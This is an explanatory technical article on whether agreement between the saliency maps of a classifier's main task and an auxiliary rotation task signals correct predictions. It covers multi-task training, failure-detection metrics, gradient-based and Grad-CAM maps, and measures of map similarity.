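# Whether saliency-map agreement across tasks indicates correct predictions in image classifiers

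## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The same network can also learn a second task, such as estimating how many degrees a picture has been rotated. For each task, researchers can compute a saliency map, an image-sized grid of numbers that shows how much each region influenced one chosen output of the network. The claim is that the label is more likely to be right when the maps for the two tasks mark the same regions than when they differ.

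Given an upright photograph of a giraffe on dry grass, one branch of the network predicts the animal and the other predicts the rotation, which here is 0 degrees. If the saliency map for "giraffe" covers the head and neck, and the map for "0 degrees" covers the neck and legs, someone who accepts the idea would take the overlap as evidence for "giraffe". If the rotation map lay along the horizon instead, the same person would be suspicious of that answer. Neither judgement requires knowing what the animal is, which makes the idea attractive because a classifier in use receives pictures that nobody has labelled.

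Medical imaging uses a looser form of the idea. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the practice of showing a heatmap with each prediction, on the assumption that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. The two-task version replaces the reader's check with a comparison to a second map.

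### One network, two heads

A two-headed network has early layers that both tasks share, followed by one output branch (a head) per task. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) traces this arrangement to Caruana's 1993 work. The main task, here naming the animal, is the one whose answers matter, and the other is the auxiliary task.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a well-known Y-shaped network in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Its auxiliary task was to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, they split a 26-layer network after the second of its three groups of layers. Each head had its own third group, with the same architecture except for the number of outputs.

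A head outputs logits, one raw score per class, which the network converts into probabilities. A saliency map is computed for one chosen output, so a single photograph yields both a "giraffe" map and a "0 degrees" map. Many of the published comparisons use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by weighting a layer's feature maps with gradients of the chosen output.

Joint training teaches both tasks at once. A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over n training images:

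(1/n) Σ [ ℓₘ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₑ, θₘ) + ℓₛ(xᵢ; θₑ, θₛ) ]

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label, θₑ are the weights of the shared layers, and θₘ and θₛ are the weights of the main and auxiliary heads. The shared weights appear in both terms, so each training step updates them using the sum of two gradients. The weights of the animal head appear only in the main loss, so the rotation task affects that head only through the shared features. No term compares the two heads or lowers the loss when they use the same part of the image, so any agreement between their maps is a by-product of training.

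The auxiliary loss doesn't include the label yᵢ because whoever rotates the image knows the angle, so no human labelling is needed. Using such tasks can also improve accuracy. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, adding the rotation task cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.9% to 8.1%. (They also used the auxiliary loss to adjust the network on each new image, a method known as test-time training.) Ruder lists several mechanisms behind such gains. In "attention focusing", the extra task gives more evidence about which features matter when the data are noisy. In "eavesdropping", the network uses an auxiliary task to learn a feature that is hard to learn from the main task. An unrelated task can also make the main task worse, an effect called negative transfer.

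Attention focusing is close to the intuition behind comparing maps, but it concerns features the network learns over all of training and does not guarantee anything about a single image.

### Three claims that sound alike

This section concerns the per-image claim that a correct main prediction is more likely when the maps agree than when they differ. Map agreement is a measure of how similar the two tasks' maps of an image are. Testing the claim requires comparing accuracy on images with agreeing maps to accuracy on images with differing maps. For example, a classifier might be right on 90% of images, with maps that agree on 80% of the images it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. It would then be right on 92% of the images with agreeing maps, only slightly above its overall accuracy, and on 82% of those with differing maps. If the maps also agreed on 80% of the wrong images, accuracy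 would be 90% in both groups, and agreement would carry no information about correctness even though the maps agreed on most correct predictions.

The task-level claim is that high average agreement shows something about the whole network, either that its tasks are aligned, meaning that improving it on one task also improves it on the other, or that it will cope with new kinds of images. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an auxiliary loss with adjustable parameters and drew Grad-CAM maps for it and for the main loss on art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. They took the similar "hot zones" as a sign that the two objectives were well aligned. *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a related argument about a single task. It argues that a model that generalises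 should use the same regions of an image whatever its style, so training should make the maps of the original and corrupted versions more similar.

The right-evidence claim is that agreement means the prediction rests on what defines the class, such as the giraffe's coat and neck rather than the savanna behind it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) pursues right evidence differently, by constraining a network's explanations during training to match domain knowledge. This should improve the network's behaviour if the explanations faithfully describe that behaviour. The method also depends on a person who knows which regions are relevant, knowledge that an auxiliary task doesn't provide.

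Either of these related claims can be true while the per-image claim is false. A network with well-aligned tasks may show high agreement on every image, including those it misclassifies. A network may also rely on exactly the right patch of spotted coat and still misclassify the animal as a leopard.

### Correct answers, shortcuts and shifted images

A prediction is correct when the class with the highest score matches the image's label. Correctness does not depend on how the network chose that class, so a prediction can be right for the wrong reason, meaning that it is correct but was decided by a feature that does not define the class.

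Such a feature is a shortcut. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Their larger examples include a classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them. Another classifier, built to find pneumonia, had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each.

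Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain why ordinary testing misses a network's reliance on accidental correlations. The validation and test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images, such as a copyright tag on the horse pictures or snow behind the wolves, so accuracy stays high until the network is used in a setting where the correlation changes or disappears.

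Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates shifts that preserve the labels from shifts that introduce new classes. A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears can still correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar breed, but any prediction it makes on a meerkat is wrong because a meerkat is neither.

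This matters for any signal that comes from maps. Even if differing maps revealed shortcuts perfectly, most of the answers flagged would be correct on images like those in training, where grass still goes with cows. The signal would start to pick out errors only when the cows appeared on a beach. A signal that responds to unfamiliar images has a similar weakness, since the classifier may name the unfamiliar ape correctly. Jaeger and colleagues criticise much earlier work for testing methods on detecting shifts when the goal was to detect a classifier's mistakes.

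### How to score an error signal

Failure detection ranks individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The labels are used only afterwards, to check the ranking. Any number can serve as the ranking score, including map agreement. The usual score is confidence, which is taken from the classifier's own output, such as its top probability or its distance from the decision threshold.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, seven correct and three wrong, and a user accepts them in order from the highest score to the lowest, stopping at any point. Coverage is the share of predictions the user accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions.

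| Rank by score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | correct | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 0.25 |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 0.20 |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 0.17 |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 0.14 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 0.25 |
| 9 | correct | 90% | 0.22 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 0.30 |

Failure AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, with ties counting one half. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The wrong prediction at rank 4 has three correct ones above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has seven. The ranking therefore orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, for a failure AUROC of 0.76. An uninformative score gets 0.5. The imagined classifier with agreement on 80% of its correct and 60% of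 its wrong predictions would have a failure AUROC of 0.60.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A common summary of the curve is the average of the last column, which is 0.15 here. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives the plain formula. Lower scores are better. A perfect ranking of these ten predictions would score 0.06, and a random order would score 0.30 on average.

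The two measures can disagree. If the wrong prediction moves from rank 4 to rank 1, the failure AUROC drops to 0.62, still better than chance, while the average risk more than doubles to 0.34, worse than a random order. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the average gives too much weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. They also fault failure AUROC for ignoring the classifier's accuracy. The risk-coverage curve does depend on accuracy, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that a more accurate model therefore gets a lower curve even if its score is no better at finding errors.

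Measuring map agreement requires an auxiliary head, and joint training changes which images the classifier gets wrong. A fair test therefore compares how well agreement and confidence predict the same mistakes in the same two-headed network. Pooling predictions from several networks can also make agreement look more informative than it is. For example, one network might be right on 95 of 100 images with an agreement of 0.8 on all of them, while another is right on 80 of 100 with an agreement of 0.5 on all of them. Within each network, agreement is useless for detecting mistakes, and the failure AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the 200 predictions raises it to 0.67, only because the more accurate network has higher average agreement. Evidence for the task-level claim can thus be mistaken for evidence for the per-image claim.

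Confidence is the baseline for judging map agreement, and how well it predicts failure varies a great deal. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and found that its top probability alone reached a failure AUROC of 0.923. For findings that chest X-ray classifiers had called positive, Chapagai and colleagues measured a failure AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69 using the distance from the decision threshold. Confidence is already available for every prediction, so map agreement is worth computing only if it predicts failure better than confidence does or adds information to it.

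### From agreement to correctness

The two steps between "the maps agree" and "the answer is correct" are that both tasks use the same evidence and that this evidence is the right evidence for the main task.

Agreeing maps imply shared evidence only if the maps are faithful, meaning they show what the network actually used. Even a faithful map shows only where the network found evidence, not which feature it used there. Both maps may cover the giraffe's body while one head responds to the pattern of the coat and the other to the direction of the legs. The shared layers may also make the two maps similar regardless of what each head does with the features.

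Shared evidence is the right evidence only if the auxiliary task is a good guide to what matters for the main one, which is doubtful for rotation. The positions of sky and ground reveal an image's angle, and if every giraffe in the training set stood on savanna, the same landscape also reveals the species. Both heads could then use the landscape as a shortcut, and their saliency maps would agree. Ruder notes that joint training biases a network towards representations that are useful for several tasks, but a feature can be useful for two tasks without defining the class in either.

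The remaining step, from the right evidence to a correct answer, can fail, though it seems the safest. The animal may be half hidden, or the classification head may confuse one spotted coat with another.

The per-image claim is statistical, so it only requires these steps to hold more often for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

The other half of the claim, that differing maps indicate a wrong answer, needs a separate argument. It holds only if a network seldom identifies the animal correctly when the two tasks use different evidence, and joint training doesn't require them to use the same evidence. For example, one head can correctly identify a giraffe from its coat while the other correctly infers the rotation from the horizon, and both are using sound evidence.

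## How a saliency map is computed for each task

A gradient-based saliency map starts from one number that a network computes from an image, such as the logit for "giraffe". The gradient measures how fast that number would rise or fall if each pixel, or each value inside some layer, increased slightly. A backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the image. In a two-headed network, a researcher runs one backward pass from the animal head and another from the rotation head. Gradient-based methods differ in where the backward pass stops and how they turn the gradient into a map.

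In the formulas, z(x) is the chosen number for an image x, and xᵢ is the value of one pixel in one colour.

### Maps made from pixel gradients

The simplest map is the plain input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, z(x) = wᵀx + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of z:

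w = ∂z/∂x, evaluated at x₀

Each pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and the map keeps the largest of their absolute values. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would alter the logit most, and Simonyan and his co-authors expected those pixels to lie on the object.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that this gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, possibly because a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. But the direction may matter when comparing two tasks. If brightening a patch of the giraffe's coat raises the "giraffe" logit and lowers the "0 degrees" logit, both absolute maps highlight the patch,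 and the two heads appear to agree.

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

Mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ

In a linear classifier, the product of a pixel's value and its gradient is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls it a reasonable starting point. Maps of this product look sharper than maps of the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A pixel with the value zero never appears, so if black is stored as zero, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. With two tasks, the same photograph multiplies both gradients, so its bright regions tend to stand out in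 both maps regardless of which regions each head used.

Raw gradients are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise εⱼ added:

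M(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∂z/∂x, evaluated at x + εⱼ, with εⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²)

*SmoothGrad* found that a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well in general, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed the map little. It had no ground truth to score the maps against, so it judged them by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. This is evidence that they are easier to read, but only indirect evidence that they are more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which leaves noise in the map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%. In a two-task comparison, both heads should receive the same noisy copies. Otherwise, a difference between the random draws shows up as a difference between the tasks.

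Averaging over tiny changes doesn't help where the network's output has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input:

z(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network with a single input x computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to the network's only input. Similarly, a giraffe's coat could already contribute so much to the logit that a slightly clearer coat would not raise it further, and the plain gradient map would then leave the coat dark.

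Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values in the map add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral to within 5%, and comparing the map's total with z(x) − z(x′) helps check whether the steps were small enough.

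Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. The axioms concern how a method divides up an output, so they do not imply that two outputs with similar divisions are correct.

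The baseline needs care with a rotation head. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the map accounts for the whole prediction. A classifier with 1,000 classes can give "giraffe" a probability near zero on a black image. But a rotation head has only four answers, and their probabilities add to one even on a black image, so at least one angle gets 0.25 or more. If the head gives every angle 0.25 on the black image and gives "0 degrees" 0.95 on the photograph, the rotation map adds up to 0.70, and the remaining 0.25 is not assigned to any region.

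### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a small grid showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient over all Z positions of a channel to get one weight for it:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

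Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k at row i and column j. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

Clipping sets the map's negative values to zero. This removes regions that count against the chosen class and probably belong to something else in the picture. In a test of how well the maps locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rose from 59.7% to 75.0% without clipping.

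A Grad-CAM map is coarse. For the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 values, which software enlarges to the size of the image. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) uses the same method, computing the map from the last convolutional layer for the predicted class and laying the enlarged map over the X-ray. Much of the smoothness of a Grad-CAM picture therefore comes from the enlargement. If a single cell covers both the giraffe's neck and some sky, two maps can overlap on the neck even if one head used the neck and the other used the sky.

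The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and still record where they are. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse. The choice is harder for networks such as the one by Sun and colleagues, in which each head has its own last convolutional layer with its own channels. Maps from those layers reflect what each head does after the split, but they combine different features. Maps from the last shared layer combine the same features, but that layer is earlier and less precise. This problem does not arise when each head is only a final linear layer, because both maps then come from the same last convolutional layer.

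### Which number to differentiate

For one task, a saliency map is usually computed from the logit of the class the network predicted. With two tasks, it is less obvious what to compute the maps from, and the choice determines whether they could be used to flag likely errors when the true label is unknown.

| Number differentiated | Does it need the true class? | What the map responds to |
|---|---|---|
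| Logit of the predicted class | No | Evidence for the answer the network gave |
| Logit of the true class | Yes | Evidence for the right answer |
| Supervised loss of the main task | Yes | Whatever makes the prediction worse or better |
| Logit of the rotation angle | No | Evidence for the image's orientation |
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities | No | Whatever makes the network more or less certain |
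| Consistency loss between two versions of an image | No | Whatever makes the two outputs differ |
| Depth or another dense output, summed over pixels | No, if the choice of pixels needs no label | Evidence for the output in those pixels |

A map of the true class is useful for studying mistakes afterwards. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for both the predicted class and the correct class on photographs that a VGG network had misclassified, and some of the errors then looked reasonable. But someone who knows the correct class can compare it with the prediction directly and does not need a warning. Using true-class maps in an experiment would also distort the result. The true-class map is the same as the predicted-class map when the prediction is correct, but it comes from a different logit when the prediction is wrong. Map agreement could then separate right from wrong predictions because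 of that change of logit.

A supervised loss depends on the label in a less visible way. The usual loss for classification is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true class y. Its gradient is

∂ℓ/∂x = Σₖ (pₖ − [k = y]) · ∂zₖ/∂x

where zₖ is the logit of class k, and [k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network that knows only giraffes and leopards gives "leopard" 0.9 and "giraffe" 0.1. If the animal is a giraffe, the gradient is 0.9 times the leopard logit's gradient minus 0.9 times the giraffe logit's gradient. If it is a leopard, the two coefficients are −0.1 and +0.1. The photograph and the network's output are the same in both cases, yet the gradient is nine times larger in the first and points the opposite way. After Grad-CAM's clipping, the two possible maps have no region in common, and the user cannot tell which one to draw.

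If the predicted class replaces y, the map can be computed when the classifier is in use, but it then shows what would make the network more or less sure of the answer it already gave.

The same example has a sign problem. Evidence for a class raises its logit but lowers its loss. Grad-CAM keeps only positive influence, so a map drawn directly from a loss marks the regions that increase the loss, which are evidence for other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately reverse the gradient to make "counterfactual explanations", which mark regions that would make the network change its decision. Comparing a "giraffe" logit map with a rotation loss map therefore compares evidence for one answer with evidence against another, unless the researcher flips the sign of the loss. The signs at least match if both maps come from losses, like the maps Chen and colleagues drew for a main and an auxiliary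 loss.

#### Logits and probabilities

Between the logit of the predicted class and its probability, Grad-CAM uses the logit. Simonyan and colleagues gave an argument for this choice when they used gradients to synthesise typical images of a class: a network can raise the probability of "giraffe" by lowering the logits of all the other animals, without finding anything more giraffe-like in the image. The gradient of the probability contains those other logits:

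∂p_c/∂x = p_c · ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x )

A logit's map can also show evidence that has no effect on the prediction. Adding the same quantity g(x) to every logit of the main head changes each logit's map by ∂g/∂x but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Part of a "giraffe" map may therefore show evidence that raises every animal's logit equally. If the rotation map covers the same region, the maps agree on evidence that played no part in the choice of "giraffe". Differentiating the gap between the two highest logits, here "giraffe" minus "leopard", removes the common part. Smilkov and colleagues did something similar with pictures that contained two objects. They rescaled the maps of both classes and subtracted one from the other to see how well each method distinguished the objects.

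#### The auxiliary number

For the rotation task, the user can leave the photograph unrotated and differentiate the "0 degrees" logit, or rotate it by 90 degrees, differentiate the "90 degrees" logit, and rotate the map back before comparing maps. The angle is known only relative to the photograph as received, so a photograph taken with a tilted camera still counts as 0 degrees.

Other auxiliary tasks have no classes. One option is entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities: H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It needs no label, and its derivative with respect to a logit is

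∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

The gradient of the entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and when every class has an equal share, so an entropy map fades as the prediction approaches either case. Most software rescales a map so that its brightest point is 1, which hides the fading and can make a negligible gradient look large.

A consistency loss has a similar problem. It measures how far apart the network's outputs are for two versions of an image, for example as the squared distance ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖². The gradient with respect to the first output is 2(f(x) − f(x̃)), which is zero when the outputs are equal. There is therefore no map to compare when the network gives both versions the same output, which is the behaviour that training with this loss encourages.

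A dense output, such as a depth estimate for every pixel, contains thousands of numbers. Before computing a saliency map, the researcher has to combine some of them into one, usually by adding them up over a group of pixels. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues did this for pruned multi-task networks in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*. They divided the range of depths into five equal bands and the directions that surfaces face into eight groups, then computed Grad-CAM for each band and group. For outputs that assign a class to each pixel, they used an existing method, Seg-Grad-CAM, on all the pixels of one class.

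The predicted depth at a pixel usually depends mostly on the image around that pixel, so a saliency map for the nearest depth band tends to highlight whatever is closest to the camera. If that is the giraffe, the depth map overlaps with the "giraffe" map largely because the researcher chose that band. Summing the predicted depth over all pixels instead would spread the depth map across the scene and reduce its agreement with the "giraffe" map.

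### Networks without a class score

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images and often output an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image without naming anything in it. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of drawing saliency maps for such networks.

Some earlier work applied Grad-CAM to a contrastive loss, which is small when two versions of one image have similar embeddings and different images have dissimilar embeddings. Bouayed and colleagues object that this loss depends heavily on how many images are processed together in a batch and on how the two versions were made. The map for the giraffe photograph could therefore change if the other photographs in its batch were different.

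The other approach doesn't use gradients. EigenCAM flattens each channel into a row of numbers, stacks the rows into a table, and uses singular value decomposition to find the combination of channels that captures the most variation, which gives the weights. Bouayed and colleagues argue that flattening loses the relation between the image's rows and columns, so they use a Tucker decomposition instead, which works directly on the three-dimensional stack of channels. They report that this improves explanations by about 50% over EigenCAM.

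Grad-CAM has been called "label-dependent", but in that usage the term covers any map computed for a particular class, including the class the model predicts. A map for the predicted class doesn't need a human label.

EigenCAM, a gradient-free method, computes its weights from the feature maps alone, so at a shared layer it produces the same map for the animal head and the rotation head. The two maps therefore agree perfectly on every image, whether or not the predictions are correct. EigenCAM could compare the heads only at layers after the split.

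### Why maps from a shared layer overlap

Grad-CAM does use different weights for each head, but at a shared layer it applies them to the same feature maps. Let αₖ be the main head's weights and βₖ the auxiliary head's. Before clipping, the two maps are

Σₖ αₖAᵏ and Σₖ βₖAᵏ

A channel with very large values can dominate both sums, even if neither head gives it much weight. For example, a 2×2 grid with three channels could have main weights (0.3, 1, 0) and auxiliary weights (0.3, 0, 1), so each head gives the most weight to a channel that the other ignores.

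| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Main map | Auxiliary map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that are proportional and 0 for two that have no overlap. It is 0.09/1.09, or 0.08, for the two heads' weights and 9/13, or 0.69, for their maps. Both maps are brightest at the top left because channel 1 is very strong there, and a viewer would conclude that the two heads use the same part of the image.

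The general formula makes the cause explicit. Let Gₖₗ be the sum over all positions of Aᵏᵢⱼ times Aˡᵢⱼ, which is large when channels k and l are both strong in the same places. The cosine of the unclipped maps is

αᵀGβ / √( αᵀGα · βᵀGβ )

If all channels were equally strong and never overlapped, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the maps would be exactly as similar as the weights. In the example, the diagonal entries of G are 100, 4 and 4, so channel 1 counts 25 times as much as either of the others.

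Channels that overlap in space add to the effect. If channel 3's value of 2 were at the top right instead of the bottom right, both maps would have the values 3 and 2 along the top row, and their cosine would be 1, even though the cosine of the weights would still be 0.08.

The two maps tend to overlap, but not always. If the rotation head gave channel 1 a weight of −0.3, its map would be −3 at the top left before clipping and 0 afterwards. Only the bottom right would remain, and the two clipped maps would not overlap. Maps from the same features do differ in practice. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows a picture of a domed building in which the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

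Pixel gradients also share a factor. By the chain rule, the gradient of either logit with respect to the image is Jᵀg, where g is the logit's gradient at the last shared layer and J contains the derivatives of the shared features with respect to the pixels. Only g differs between the heads, so pixels to which the shared features are very sensitive tend to be bright in both maps. How much the shared factor matters depends on the method. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a version of the pixel gradient that passes back only positive signals, produced nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM separated them. Guided Backpropagation is therefore a poor choice for testing whether two tasks use the same evidence.

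The matrix G depends on the image and the shared layers and does not include whether the prediction is right, so the two maps should agree to some extent on both correct and wrong predictions. But G varies between images, and clear photographs, which are easier to classify, might more often have one strong channel. Agreement would then predict correctness to some extent, but mainly because it measures how strongly the shared features respond, which the classifier's confidence may already capture.

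### When the map is a rearranged score

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over all positions, followed by a linear layer that computes the logits. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this design gives a map almost for free. If wₖ is the linear layer's weight from channel k to a class and b is the class's bias, a constant added to the score, then

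z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Both sums are finite, so their order can be swapped:

z = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ )

The expression in brackets is the class activation map at position (i, j). Its average over the image equals the logit minus the bias. (Zhou and colleagues define pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.) Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives the same map for such a network, except that each weight is divided by Z. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map therefore sums to the logit minus the bias. This no longer holds after clipping if the map has negative values.

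In the two-by-two grid, the map's average equals the logit minus the bias if the main weights (0.3, 1, 0) belong to a linear layer after pooling. The channel averages are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the logit minus the bias is 0.3 × 2.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.25. The map's values of 3, 2, 0 and 0 also average 1.25.

Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map is "an exact rearrangement of the class score" and conclude that it is not independent evidence about the decision it explains. The map's overall level gives a user no information beyond the logit, so any further information must lie in how the total is spread over the image. Cosine similarity compares only this spread.

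Pooling, however, discards the spatial arrangement of the features before the head computes its answer. Suppose both heads in the example are linear layers after pooling, and channel 3's value again moves from the bottom right to the top right. Every channel average stays the same, so both heads produce exactly the same logits, predictions and confidence as before, while the cosine between their maps rises from 0.69 to 1. Because agreement can change while the logits stay the same, it could provide information about correctness that confidence does not. That information would have to come from a link between the layout of the features and the chance of a mistake, and neither head uses that layout to compute its answer.

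## How agreement between two maps is measured

Several measures express the agreement between two maps as a single number, including cosine similarity, correlation coefficients, overlap scores for the brightest regions, and an index from image-quality testing. These measures can give widely different scores for the same pair of maps. When two measures rank the images differently, they also flag different predictions as possible failures.

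### Several measures on one pair of maps

Suppose the two maps of the giraffe photograph are three-by-three grids. The giraffe fills the centre column, with its head at the top and its legs at the bottom.

| Row | "giraffe": left | centre | right | "0 degrees": left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

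The "giraffe" map is brightest on the head, and the rotation map is brightest on the legs. In both maps, every cell on the animal is brighter than every background cell.

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the values of cell i in the two maps. Cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ² )

which here is 556/√(860 × 648), or 0.74. It ranges from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 if neither map has negative values. Its weakness is that a faint, even glow across both maps counts as agreement. Adding 10 to every cell of both maps raises the cosine to 0.93, although neither pattern has changed.

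Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean before taking the cosine, so the glow has no effect. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.49 for this pair. A few bright cells can still dominate it. Here, the centre cell alone supplies over a third of the numerator.

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two cells are equal, this simplifies to a formula that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) includes in its list of similarity measures:

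ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here dᵢ is the difference between a cell's two ranks and n is the number of cells. The squared differences add up to 78, so ρ is 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. ρ is low because the six background cells are in opposite orders in the two maps, and Spearman gives faint cells as much weight as bright ones. Putting the background cells in the same order in both maps would raise ρ to 0.93 but the cosine only to 0.79. Clipped Grad-CAM maps often have many zeros, so they need the version of Spearman that gives tied cells their average rank.

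The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), compares two masks, each made of the cells in one map that are at or above some threshold. It is the number of cells in both masks divided by the number in at least one, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 25% of each map's brightest value, the masks share three of five cells and the index is 0.60. At 30%, both masks contain exactly the animal, and the index is 1. At 50% it is 0.33, and at 75% it is 0. A researcher could therefore report perfect agreement or none for the same two maps, depending on the threshold chosen.

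*Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) uses the related Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so the two measures always rank pairs of masks in the same order.

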